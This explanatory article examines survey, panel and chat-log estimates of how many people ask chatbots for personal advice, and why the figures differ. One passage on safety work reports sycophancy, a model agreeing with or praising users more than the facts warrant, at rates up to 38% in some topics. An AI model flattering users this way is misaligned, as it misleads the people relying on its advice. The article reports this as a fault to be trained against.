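# How Many People Rely on Chatbots for Advice, and How Far the Numbers Can Be Trusted

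## What counts as relying on a chatbot for advice, and how can anyone measure it?

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that about half of US adults now use one. Many of these people ask chatbots about their own lives, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, whether to take a job, or what to say to a friend they have hurt. Pollsters, academics and chatbot companies have tried to count how many people do this, and their estimates differ greatly.

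*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, puts requests for personal guidance at about 6% of conversations. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, by the economist David Deming, gives 1.9% as the share of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection. Pew found that 20% of US adults use chatbots for medical advice. The Miami Herald's *The rise of fin-AI* cites a figure from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma that 66% of Americans who had used generative AI, a category that includes chatbots, said they had asked it for financial advice. All of these numbers get quoted as the share of people, or of activity, that involves "using AI for advice". Much of the spread comes from counting different acts, among different groups, over different periods, rather than from errors.

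### Use, asking, relying, depending

Suppose a runner called Maria has used a chatbot for months to turn recipes into shopping lists. She uses the chatbot, but not for advice. Then, six weeks before a half marathon, she gets a sore knee and types, "Should I keep training on this knee?" Now she is seeking advice, which here means asking what one should do or think about a matter in one's own life. If she had typed "What causes knee pain in runners?", she would have been asking for a general fact, although she might have had her own knee in mind.

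A chatbot suggests that a runner take two weeks of rest, so she rests and cancels her physiotherapy appointment. She is relying on the chatbot because she has let its answer change what she does. By the following spring, she consults it before every run, feels uneasy deciding without it, and has stopped calling the friend who used to coach her. She now depends on it, meaning that she would find the habit hard to give up and it has replaced other help.

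Maria can do one of these without doing the next. She can ask and ignore the answer. She can also rest because she had already decided to, in which case the chatbot changed nothing, even though she could truthfully tell a pollster that she followed its advice. Measuring reliance therefore means comparing what she did with what she would have done otherwise, which nobody records. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows a version of this problem. About three quarters of the people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later reported following its advice, but so did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies.

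Academic definitions make similar distinctions. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat reliance as a behavior and trust as a state of mind. They use "overreliance" for single lapses, such as accepting a wrong answer, and "overdependence" for a lasting pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgment. Either can occur without the other. The opposite failure is under-reliance, which the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice. Maria's reliance did her good if two weeks of rest was the right call.

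Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *LLMs as Oracles* why reliance on chatbots for personal advice is so hard to measure. A physiotherapist could judge whether advice in their field was right, but nobody can settle a question like whether to leave one's husband. Researchers also have few private chats to study, a transcript often leaves it unclear whether the user followed the answer, and the consequences may not show within any one conversation. *LLMs as Oracles* therefore studies requests for advice, as a necessary first step. Most of the percentages above also measure requests rather than reliance, however they were headlined.

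News coverage sometimes confuses asking for advice with acting on it. Intuit Credit Karma reported that 66% of people who had used generative AI asked it for financial advice, and that 85% of those who asked acted on the recommendations. Fortune's *80% of millennials and Gen Z who used AI for financial advice* (2025) instead reported that two thirds of people who had used AI for financial advice said they followed it. By Intuit's figures, 56% of generative AI users (0.66 × 0.85) both asked and acted. A reader who sees only one of these three percentages can't tell which group or behavior it measures.

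### Who is in the base, and over what period

The percentage of people who use chatbots for advice depends on whether it is a share of chatbot users or of all adults. In the Pew survey, 42% of chatbot users said they use chatbots for medical advice, which is 20% of all adults because only 49% of adults use chatbots. For emotional support or advice, the figures are 20% of chatbot users and 10% of all adults.

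Company figures are usually shares of conversations or messages, and converting them into shares of users requires more information, such as how the requests are spread among users. Suppose 6% of conversations are requests for guidance and every user has 20 conversations a month. If each conversation independently has a 6% chance of being such a request, the chance that a user makes none in a month is 0.94 to the power of 20, or about 29%, so 71% of users ask at least once. Over a week with five conversations, 27% would. But if a small group of users asks only for guidance and everyone else never does, then 6% of users ask, over any period. Real users presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

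Measurements also depend on whether researchers count conversations or messages. A long talk about a failing marriage is one conversation but may be forty messages. Deming, who co-wrote the main study of ChatGPT's logs, explains that many people keep one continuous conversation that jumps between topics, while a single message is often unclear without context. As a compromise, the researchers classified each message using up to ten earlier ones as context.

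A question that covers a longer period should count more people. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information and advice in the past year. When KFF asked about use at least once a month, the figure was 29%. West Health (2026), a non-profit that polls jointly with Gallup, puts the figure for the past 30 days at one in four adults, yet Pew found only 20% with a question that had no time limit. The period cannot explain this difference, because anyone who has done something in the past month has also done it at some time.

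Pew's wording may be part of the explanation. Its survey asked "Do you ever use" a chatbot, where earlier rounds had asked "Have you ever used" one, so someone who tried one once in 2023 could reasonably answer no to the newer question. The definition of AI probably explains more. West Health asked about AI tools as well as chatbots, and the West Health-Gallup list of possible tools includes search-engine summaries, smartwatches, fitness apps and symptom checkers. Gallup found that 61% of the recent users had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and 55% had used AI inside a web search. The recent users were a quarter of adults, so about 15% of adults had used a general chatbot in the past month, which is below Pew's 20%, as a past-month figure should be. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two surveys also differ in dates and in how they describe the health questions.

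Search summaries matter here because they reach more people than chatbots do. In the Pew survey, which asked about summaries and smart speakers separately from chatbots, 60% of adults said they read the summaries and 35% owned a smart speaker. If Maria had typed her knee question into a search engine and read the summary at the top, she would have gotten advice from an AI without choosing to consult one. In discussing its own results, KFF likewise says that much of the public may be getting health information from AI without looking for it.

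Studies differ most in what they call advice. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 49% of messages in a category named "Asking", which includes requests for information of any kind, and concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. A narrower category from the same research, "Practical Guidance", covers 28.3% of messages, but its largest part is tutoring. Anthropic counted only conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, and left out general questions. Surveys vary just as much. The headline figure in Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) covers people who looked up a disease, and Maria's question about runners in general would count as such a lookup.

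### Three ways of finding out

Of the three instruments, only surveys reach people who never use a chatbot, so only they directly give a share of all adults. They also cover every company's product at once. The better ones use a probability panel, a standing group of respondents whom the pollster recruited at random from the whole population. Cheaper ones use an opt-in panel, whose members signed up themselves, usually for pay. The pollster then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in age, education and so on. But survey answers depend on what people remember, how they understood the question, and what they are willing to admit. Maria, for example, might not think of her knee question as "medical advice".

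Company logs record what people typed and what the model replied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed logs from OpenAI's consumer product. OpenAI says the study covered 1.5 million conversations. A classifier, in this case a language model, sorted the messages into categories, and no researcher read them. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory, but each company has logs only for its own users, and they don't show what happens after the user closes the window, such as whether Maria rested. Anthropic acknowledges that its own data can't settle the question "did Claude change anyone's mind, and who would they have asked instead?"

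Outsiders can also get chat histories without going through the company. Some are in public collections, such as WildChat, which holds millions of conversations with ChatGPT models. Others come from data donation, where users download their own history and share either the text or labels derived from it. Donation lets a researcher follow the same person for years and compare the chats with that person's own account of them, but the samples are small and unusual. Of 932 people who started the screening survey for Cheng and colleagues, 139 qualified and 52 finished. All 52 had to be regular users of ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, so the sample is useful for studying how such people ask for advice but can't show how common they are.

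### Errors that a bigger sample leaves in place

Measurements of chatbot use can be wrong about who gets counted or what gets recorded. Coverage error is a mistake of the first kind. It occurs when the people a survey or log can reach differ from the people it is supposed to describe, as when a log of Claude users is used to represent the public. Refusals cause a similar problem. Pew's panel is among the more careful ones, and 87% of the members it invited completed the 2026 survey, but the cumulative response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join or dropped out earlier. Pew weights the results on many characteristics, including how often people go online, to try to correct for this.

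Measurement error, the other kind, occurs when a study samples the right people but records their behaviour incorrectly. The question may be vague, respondents may misremember or want to look good, or a classifier may label a request for advice as "information".

Either sort of error can be random or can lean one way, which statisticians call bias. Suppose, for example, that half of all adults use chatbots and 40% of those users ask for advice, so the true figure is 20% of adults. If a pollster uses an online panel in which three quarters of the members use chatbots, the expected result is 0.75 × 40%, or 30%. Suppose also that one in ten of the members who never asked for advice say yes because they take "advice" to mean any useful answer. That adds 7 points, for an expected result of 37%.

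In 95 out of 100 surveys of 1,000 people, the result would fall within about 3 points of 37%. The margin of random error shrinks to 1 point with 10,000 respondents and to a tenth of a point with a million, but the million-person survey would still be off by 17 points.

A published margin of error covers only random error. Pew's is 1.6 percentage points for all adults, and Pew warns that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce further error. The margin of error is least informative for chat logs. Anthropic's 6% is based on roughly 639,000 conversations, so its random error is less than a tenth of a point, but the figure would still change if the classifier used a different definition of "guidance".

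### What depends on the count

Anthropic has already used its count to guide safety work, by deciding where to train against sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts warrant. The rate was highest in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, compared with 25% for relationships. The company worked on relationships because people ask about them so much more often that they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. That is a sensible way to choose, but it depends on an accurate estimate of how often people ask about each subject.

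Overreliance is also among the risks that specialists assess for governments and companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, includes it in a category that extends to emotional dependence. A regulator deciding whom to protect needs to know who is affected, such as the 14% of recent users of AI health information who told Gallup they had turned to it because they could not pay for a doctor's visit. A share of messages does not identify these people. Five hundred messages about a breakup could come from one person or from five hundred people, and a regulator would face quite different problems in the two cases.

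## How many people say they ask chatbots for advice?

Three pollsters that choose their respondents at random, Pew, KFF and Gallup (working with West Health), ran six surveys of Americans about AI and health between October 2025 and June 2026. The headline results range from 7% to 34% of adults. In these surveys, the pollsters asked less about emotional support, and none of the published questions covers whether people consult chatbots about money or a family quarrel.

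### Six questions about health

Pew asked about health three times, in three different ways. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked how often people get health information from each of seven sources, from doctors to social media. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users about medical advice as one use among several. In June, Pew asked chatbot users about eight health-related reasons for using chatbots. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the wording and result for each reason, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) combines the results into one figure.

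KFF ran one poll in February and March 2026 and another in May. The Gallup survey dates from late 2025, and its results appear in West Health's press release and in Raynes and Maese's article, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's own words, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Survey | Wording | Period | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
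| Pasquini and colleagues, October 2025, 5,111 adults | How often people get health information from AI chatbots | None stated | All adults | 7% often or extremely often, 15% sometimes, 18% rarely, 59% never |
| West Health and Gallup, October to December 2025, 5,660 adults, ±2.1 points | Use of "an AI tool or chatbot" for health information or advice | Probably the past 30 days | All adults | 25% |
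| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026, 5,119 adults, ±1.6 points | "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" Item: "To get medical advice" | Ever | All adults | 20% |
| KFF, February to March 2026, 1,343 adults, ±3 points | Seeking information or advice on physical or mental health from AI tools or chatbots | Past year | All adults | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026, 2,480 adults, ±3 points | "How often, if at all, do you use" AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice?" | None stated | All adults | 29% at least monthly, 31% occasionally, 41% never |
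| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults, ±1.8 points | "Do you ever use" AI chatbots "for the following health and medical reasons?" Eight reasons | Ever | All adults | 34% for at least one reason |

The same person can be counted in some of these percentages and not in others, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose Maria, the runner with the sore knee, asked a chatbot about it two months before a pollster contacted her, and has asked nothing about her health since. On Pew's October scale she would probably choose "rarely", so she is not in the 7%. She is not in Gallup's 25% either, if that question covers 30 days. Whether she is in the 20% depends on whether she considers a question about training to be medical advice. She is in KFF's 32%, which covers the past year. In KFF's May poll she would answer "occasionally", so she is not in the 29%. She would be in Pew's 34%, because one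 of the eight reasons is deciding whether to see a healthcare provider, and she cancelled her physiotherapy after reading the chatbot's answer.

West Health and Gallup don't give a period for the 25%, though both attach "the past 30 days" to their follow-up questions. A 30-day period would fit KFF's results well. KFF's monthly figure rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, about half a point a month, which would put it near 26% at the time of the Gallup survey.

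### Why the format matters so much

Pew's figure for adults who use chatbots for health advice went from 20% in February to 34% in June, and almost none of that increase can be growth. Over the same four months, the share of adults who use chatbots at all only went from 49% to 51%, but Pew changed its question. In February, it asked about medical advice in a single item, and 42% of chatbot users said yes. In June, it listed eight concrete reasons, and about two thirds said yes to at least one. A list like that helps people remember what they have done, but it also counts uses other than advice, since one of the reasons was simply getting health information quickly.

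KFF's two polls are harder to reconcile. In the first, 32% of adults said they had used AI for health in the past year, while in the second, about 59% said they used it for health at least occasionally. If both figures were right, roughly a quarter of all adults would be using AI for health less than once a year. The 59% is also higher than the 51% who told Pew a month later that they ever use a chatbot for anything.

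The difference is probably partly because KFF, like West Health, asked about "AI tools" as well as chatbots. KFF also asked everyone, while Pew gave its health list only to people who had already said they use chatbots. "Occasionally" is also an easy answer for people who aren't sure. So is Pew's "rarely", which would bring the October figure to about 40% if counted. Neither answer is a good basis for estimating how many people use chatbots for health.

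The pollsters agree much more closely on particular tasks. Pew found that 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and KFF found that 16% had used AI for this in the past year. For understanding lab results, Pew's figure is 20% and KFF's is 19%, although KFF's question also covered other tests and diagnoses. For treatments, the figures are 22% and 19%. Pew found that 25% use chatbots to try to find the cause of symptoms, and KFF found that 27% had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a condition.

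Deciding whether to see a doctor is the item closest to asking for advice in the strict sense, because the person is asking what to do. About 15% of US adults is a well-supported figure for that one decision. The 32% and 34% figures cover a wider group that includes people who only wanted a lab report explained.

### Emotional support, teenagers and other advice

The same thing happens with emotional matters. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. KFF found that a higher share, 16%, had asked AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. But when KFF asked what those people had used it for, 11% of all adults had wanted advice or coping skills, close to Pew's 10%, and 9% had talked through personal concerns, as they might with a companion.

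Few people ask AI about their mental health without also asking about their physical health. In KFF's poll, 29% had asked about physical health, 16% about mental health, and 32% about either, so about 13% had asked about both and only 3% about mental health alone. Young adults are much more likely than older adults to use AI for this kind of help. One in five adults under 30 told Pew that they turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 28% of that age group told KFF that they had used AI for mental health. Uninsured adults were also more likely to have used AI for mental health (30%) than insured adults (14%).

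Pew's survey of teenagers, published in February 2026, found that 12% had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is lower than the figure for adults under 30. The difference may be real, but it may also reflect how pollsters reach minors. They normally go through a parent, who has to consent and may be in the room while the teenager answers. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot about a parent's drinking, for example, has a reason to answer "no". The survey data can't show how much each explanation contributes, so 12% is better read as a minimum.

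The surveys show similar differences by age in who asks about health, but not by income. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for at least one of the eight health reasons, compared with 17% of those 65 and over. They also found a wide income gap, with 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults using them. KFF found much less variation in monthly use, at about three in ten across income groups. Both could be right if better-off people are more likely to have tried chatbots at some point, while poorer people who use them do so more often. KFF's earlier poll gives this some support, since a third of people with incomes under $40,000 who had used AI for health named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason.

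None of these figures gives the share of adults who ask chatbots for advice of any kind. Pew's February survey asked about three uses that come close: medical advice (20% of adults), diet and fitness information (20%) and emotional support or advice (10%). The published results don't show how far these groups overlap, so the share of adults who do at least one of the three could be anywhere from 20%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to about 49%, the share who use chatbots at all, if they barely overlap.

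### How a base gets lost

Pew found that 20% of all adults get medical advice from chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues printed the shares of chatbot users in a separate table. Good Morning America reported the all-adult figures (42% for searching for information, 38% for work and 20% for medical advice) as shares of "adults who used chatbots". A viewer who knew that half of adults use chatbots would conclude that 10% of adults, rather than 20%, get medical advice from them.

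Readers can easily mix up the groups behind Pew's percentages without noticing, because 42% appears twice. It is the share of all adults who search for information with chatbots and also the share of chatbot users who get medical advice from them. The 38% for work is a share of employed adults. Among chatbot users, 86% search for information with chatbots.

Other outlets made similar mistakes. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) said that about one in four users rely on chatbots daily. Pew found that about a quarter of all adults use them daily, which is about half of users. HealthDay (2026) wrote that more than half of the Gallup survey's respondents use AI before or after seeing a doctor, but Gallup's finding was about people who had recently used AI for health. If those people are a quarter of adults, the 59% of them who do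 their own research before a visit would be about 15% of adults.

Sometimes the source doesn't make clear which group a percentage describes. West Health and Gallup both report that 14% of recent users skipped a visit to a provider because of what AI told them, and both project this to 14 million Americans. West Health also estimates that one in four adults, or 66 million, use AI for health, but 14% of 66 million is about 9 million, and neither publication explains the difference. A total of 14 million would require 100 million recent users, or nearly four in ten adults.

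A headline can also mislead even when the article correctly states which group the percentages describe. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* correctly gave Pew's October figures of 7% and 59% as shares of adults. But it left out the people in between, including the 15% who get health information from chatbots "sometimes". Adding that 15% to the 7% gives 22%. PBS carried a story that presented this 22% and KFF's figure of about three in ten as similar findings, although Pew asked about habits and KFF asked about the past year.

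### How a random panel works

Since 2018, Pew has recruited its panel by mailing letters, each with a small incentive, to addresses drawn at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. The letter invites the adult with the next birthday, so that the person in the household who most likes taking surveys can't just volunteer. People who join receive surveys for as long as they stay on the panel. Most answer online, but 189 of the 5,119 respondents in February answered by telephone. Pew pays $5 to $15 per survey, depending on how hard a group is to reach.

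People drop out at every stage. Pew's recruitment surveys have a response rate of 12%. Of the respondents invited to join the panel, 74% agree, and 40% of those who joined were still active in February 2026. Multiplying these shares by the survey's own response rate of 87% (0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87) gives the cumulative response rate of 3%.

Pew weights the responses to try to make the sample representative of US adults. Each respondent starts with a weight that reflects their chance of selection. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known figures for the country on age, education, race, religion, party, voting in 2024, volunteering, how often people go online, and some other traits. For example, 14% of the February respondents were under 30, but that age group makes up about 19% of adults, so each young respondent had to count as about one and a third people on average.

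Weighting can move a result by more than the margin of error. In Pew's June survey, 1,919 of the 3,488 respondents (55%) used chatbots, but the weighted figure was 51%. Respondents were more likely than the public to use chatbots, and weighting corrected at least some of that difference.

Pew's weights can correct only for traits that Pew measures and has national figures for. Two 45-year-old nurses might have the same education, politics and internet habits, but one likes trying new things online, so she joined the panel and uses a chatbot, while the other threw away Pew's letter and has never used a chatbot. The weights treat the first nurse as representative of the second, which would overstate chatbot use. The survey could also understate it, if the people too busy for surveys are the ones asking chatbots for quick answers. With 97% of the intended sample missing, nobody can rule out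 an error of several percentage points in either direction.

Pew and KFF both found that about 15% of adults ask AI whether to see a doctor. Because they recruited their samples separately, a quirk of one panel is unlikely to explain the result. KFF's May poll did not use a standing panel, but reached 1,977 people through a fresh sample of addresses and another 503 by dialling random prepaid mobile numbers. Gallup also recruits separately, by telephone as well as by address, and mails a paper questionnaire to panel members without regular internet access. A bias common to everyone who answers surveys would still affect both the Pew and KFF results, and the same firm, SSRS, did the fieldwork for both.

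### Who is still missing

Pew's surveys leave out people in institutions, such as prisons, and people who speak neither English nor Spanish. Its figures for Asian Americans, who use chatbots more than any other group it reports on, include only English speakers.

Surveys may also miss people who use AI without knowing it, as Presiado, Montero and colleagues (2024) warned of their own figures in *KFF Health Misinformation Tracking Poll*. In February, 13% of adults, and 30% of those 65 and over, had heard nothing about chatbots, and 10% of adults were not sure whether they had ever read an AI summary in a search engine. The number of unknowing users could be large, because in KFF's poll of early 2026, 68% of adults had looked for health information with a search engine in the past year, more than twice the share who had knowingly used AI. Missing these users affects counts of people who receive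 AI-written health information more than counts of people who ask chatbots for advice, because most people know when they have typed a question into ChatGPT.

All six surveys are also American, so their results may not carry over to other countries. In KFF's poll, about one in five people who had used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they did so. Cost should matter less where doctor visits are free, although long waiting lists might also lead people to use AI.

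### Which trends are real

KFF's survey is the only one of these that tracks health advice over time with a repeated question. KFF compares its May 2026 result with one from June 2024 and does not mention any change in wording. Both polls combined an address sample with prepaid phone numbers. The question may have changed slightly, since the 2024 write-up refers to "AI chatbots" and the 2026 question to "AI tools or chatbots". But a small change in wording is unlikely to explain the rise from 17% to 29%, which is about three times what sampling error alone could plausibly produce.

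Pew's best-known trend shows the share of adults who use chatbots rising from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, but the two figures come from different questions. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026, it asked whether people "ever use" them. The new wording probably hides some growth, because people who have stopped using chatbots no longer count as users. Pew has asked the newer question twice in identical form, in February and June 2026, and the results, 49% and 51%, differ by less than the margin of error.

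In a longer Pew series with the same wording throughout, the share of adults who said they had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. The 44% from February 2026 again comes from the newer wording. Pew's three health figures of 22% (at least sometimes), 20% and 34% aren't a trend, and neither are KFF's 32% and 29%.

When KFF repeated its 2024 question in 2026, nearly all the growth was in less-than-daily use. The share of adults who never use AI for health information fell from 63% to 41%. Occasional users rose from 19% to 31%, monthly users from 4% to 9%, and weekly users from 7% to 13%. Daily use, the pattern most likely to involve dependence, went from 6% to 7%.

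## How far can commissioned and opt-in surveys be trusted?

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of its 121 participants ask a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and that 12% never do. In KFF's random sample, about 20% of adults used AI for health information at least weekly. Health is a narrower subject, but the bigger difference is in who answered. Park and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for pay, and 87% of them used chatbots at least a few times a week. The researchers were studying which kinds of AI advisor people prefer, and did not present the 45% as a figure for the public. But many figures that are cited as facts about the public come from people recruited in much the same way.

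Some of these surveys are also commissioned, meaning a company, charity or campaign pays for them and publicises the results. The sponsor chooses the questions and the headline. Those choices can move a figure by much more than its margin of error, and so can the recruitment method, which determines who answers.

### How an opt-in sample is made

Panel companies recruit members through advertisements, emails and apps that offer small rewards. When a client orders a survey, the company invites members until it has filled its quotas, which are target numbers for groups such as women or people over 65. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) used a panel owned by the market research firm Prodege and set quotas for gender, age and education based on US census data. It collected 1,803 completed interviews within three days.

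The polling firm YouGov uses a more elaborate method called matching. For an Elon University poll directed by Rainie and Husser (2026), YouGov drew a random sample of people from a large Census Bureau survey as a model for its own sample. It interviewed 4,268 panel members and kept the 4,031 who best matched the model on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted them on those traits and on region, home ownership and 2024 vote.

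Quotas, matching and weighting all assume that panel members behave like other people of the same age, sex, education and so on. That assumption can work reasonably well for voting, because those traits and past votes predict a lot. It is weaker for chatbot use, because people who enjoy new technology are more likely to join these panels, as they may be to join Pew's. Pew at least weights by how often people go online, while YouGov's list of weighting traits for the Elon poll includes no similar measure.

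### Why panel members use chatbots more

Britain is a good test because several organisations have asked about chatbot use there. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults through Prolific in December 2025, using the platform's "representative sample" tool, which fills quotas for age, gender and region. It found that 92.7% of respondents had used a chatbot. The paper also cites two lower figures for the UK public, 58% from a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC and 40% from a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. Growth in chatbot use can't explain a fall from 93% to 58% within months, and small differences in question wording are unlikely to.

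The sample met its quotas, but the quotas did not cover education. Of the respondents, 58.9% had a university degree, while roughly a third of adults in England and Wales had a higher qualification of any kind at the 2021 census. Most respondents (89%) also rated their own digital skills as good or very good.

Taking paid surveys also resembles a job, with hours spent at a computer or phone. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the Prolific records of 408 people, who had made 712,930 submissions in a little over three years, or about 1,750 each. Among a broader group of Prolific members, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly, while in the Ipsos survey for the BBC, 35% of the UK public used any such tool that often.

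Attitudes toward AI probably also affect who takes part. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), people who said they would be likely to join a proposed survey panel involving AI had more positive views of AI than people who said they would not. This is weaker evidence about ordinary panels, because AI was part of the offer. But many platforms show members a study's title before they choose it, so someone who dislikes chatbots may skip a survey about them.

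Having too many chatbot users in a sample can greatly inflate advice figures. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of weekly chatbot users use them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. Weekly users made up 68% of their sample, so about 21% of the sample were weekly users who did this. If only 35% of the public are weekly users and the same share of them seek support, the figure for the public is about 11%. Even that may be too high if weekly users on Prolific are keener on chatbots than weekly users elsewhere.

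In opt-in polls, a percentage of chatbot users is usually more reliable than a percentage of all adults, because the excess of chatbot users in the sample affects it less. Enock and Margetts make the sounder choice by reporting the 31% as a share of regular users.

### A quarter of Americans with an AI companion?

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the report on the YouGov poll, classifies 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". The Washington Post helped write the questionnaire and reported the results. To qualify, people had to use chatbots at least occasionally and to have used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Six were getting advice on personal matters, sharing experiences, discussing feelings, having company when lonely, role-playing and romantic chat. The seventh was "to amuse or entertain themselves", so an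 occasional chatbot user who had asked ChatGPT for a limerick would count. Of the companion users, 66% chose this purpose, far more than chose any other.

Only 38% of the companion users had asked for advice on personal matters, or about 10% of adults who use the internet (0.38 × 0.27). This matches Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice, though partly by luck, because the questions and periods differ. Among companion users who used chatbots just a few times a year, 76% had sought entertainment and 13% personal advice. When Rainie and Husser asked companion users to describe their relationship with AI, the most common answer (45%) was that it is just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator.

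Rainie and Husser published the full questionnaire, the results for each item and the weighting method, so readers can check this for themselves. But the press release and news coverage described the 27% in stronger terms. The university's press release, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, refers to "significant emotional or social interactions". The Post's article, as carried by Newsday, said that the 1,000 people in the main sample "regularly used AI for emotional and social queries", although a single use in six months was enough to qualify. The article did mention that the category included entertainment.

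Newsday also referred to adults who use the internet as "Americans", which makes little difference because nearly all American adults are online. Later in the article, it made a more important error by saying that about 6% of Anthropic's users came to Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic's figure is 6% of conversations, and the share of users could be several times higher.

### One in three Britons, and half of Americans

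The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar figure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Of 2,028 UK participants, 33% had used AI "for emotional purposes" in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. AISI describes the sample as representative of the census.

The 33%, however, comes from a questionnaire given at the start of an experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Participants had agreed to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for the next four weeks. People who strongly dislike chatbots are unlikely to sign up for that, whatever their age or region.

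Kirk and colleagues also found that heavy AI users were 11 times more likely than others to have sought emotional support or company from AI, so a survey's estimate depends heavily on the share of heavy users in its sample. Suppose that 55% of heavy users and 5% of everyone else do this. If heavy users are a fifth of the public, the true rate is 15%. A sample in which they are two fifths would give 25%. These shares are invented, since nobody has published the real ones, but they show how a sample can match the census and still produce an estimate 10 points too high.

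The question was also broad, covering "companionship, social interaction or emotional support" at any time in a year. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* opened by stating that one in three Britons "are using" AI for this, and mentioned the past year only in the next sentence. It then reported that "a majority" of those polled turned to AI for social and emotional interactions. This is probably a misreading of another result, that 68% of the people who had sought such support used general-purpose chatbots for it.

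George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025) reports a much higher figure for the United States. In it, 53.6% of respondents said they use AI to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and 15% said they do so daily. In KFF's survey, 16% said they had asked AI about mental health in the past year. The 53.6% is even slightly higher than the 51% of adults who told Pew they use chatbots at all.

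Random error in a sample of 507 people is only about 4 points either way, so something else must explain most of the gap. One likely cause is the wording of the question, which the university's announcement does not give. If "AI" covered sleep trackers and meditation apps, more people could truthfully say yes. The other likely cause is recruitment. The survey firm found respondents through what the university calls a "marketplace of online suppliers", meaning that many companies offered the survey to their own members by email or in apps. Respondents then answered in a chat-style interface, which may have put off people who avoid chatbots.

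The most striking result in the announcement is that 80% of people aged 25 to 34 use AI in this way. A sample of 507 that matches the population would contain roughly 90 people of that age, so the margin of error from random sampling alone is about 8 points. This evidence doesn't support the claim that more than half of Americans use AI for their mental health. The university has nothing obvious to sell, so a survey can produce a poor estimate without a commercial motive.

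### What a sponsor can do without falsifying anything

A sponsor that wants a big number can get one by asking whether people have "ever" done something. In May 2026, the polling company Verasight asked Americans whether they had ever used an AI companion app, and 35% said yes. That included 10% who had used one only once, 17% who had used one several times, and 8% who called themselves frequent users. Verasight headlined the results *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), though it could have announced that a third of Americans had tried one. GMX presented almost the same percentage as a large one.

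Even the 35% is hard to believe if people understood the question as Verasight intended. In the Elon poll, 8% of companion users had used Character.AI, the best-known companion service on its list, in the past six months. That is about 2% of adults who use the internet. Many of Verasight's respondents were probably thinking of ChatGPT.

The answer options can affect a survey's results as much as the question does. The Elon poll asked the same 1,000 people about friendship with AI twice. When they could call AI just a tool, mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, or somewhat like a friend or confidante, 17% chose the last option. When a later question asked directly whether they considered AI to be a friend, 31% said yes. Elon University put the 31% at the top of its findings. The two results equal about 5% and 8% of adults who use the internet.

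Headlines can also imply a trend that the survey didn't measure. The Oxford Internet Institute announced Enock and Margetts's results under the heading that UK adults "increasingly" seek emotional support from AI. Enock and Margetts had surveyed people only once, so their results can't show an increase.

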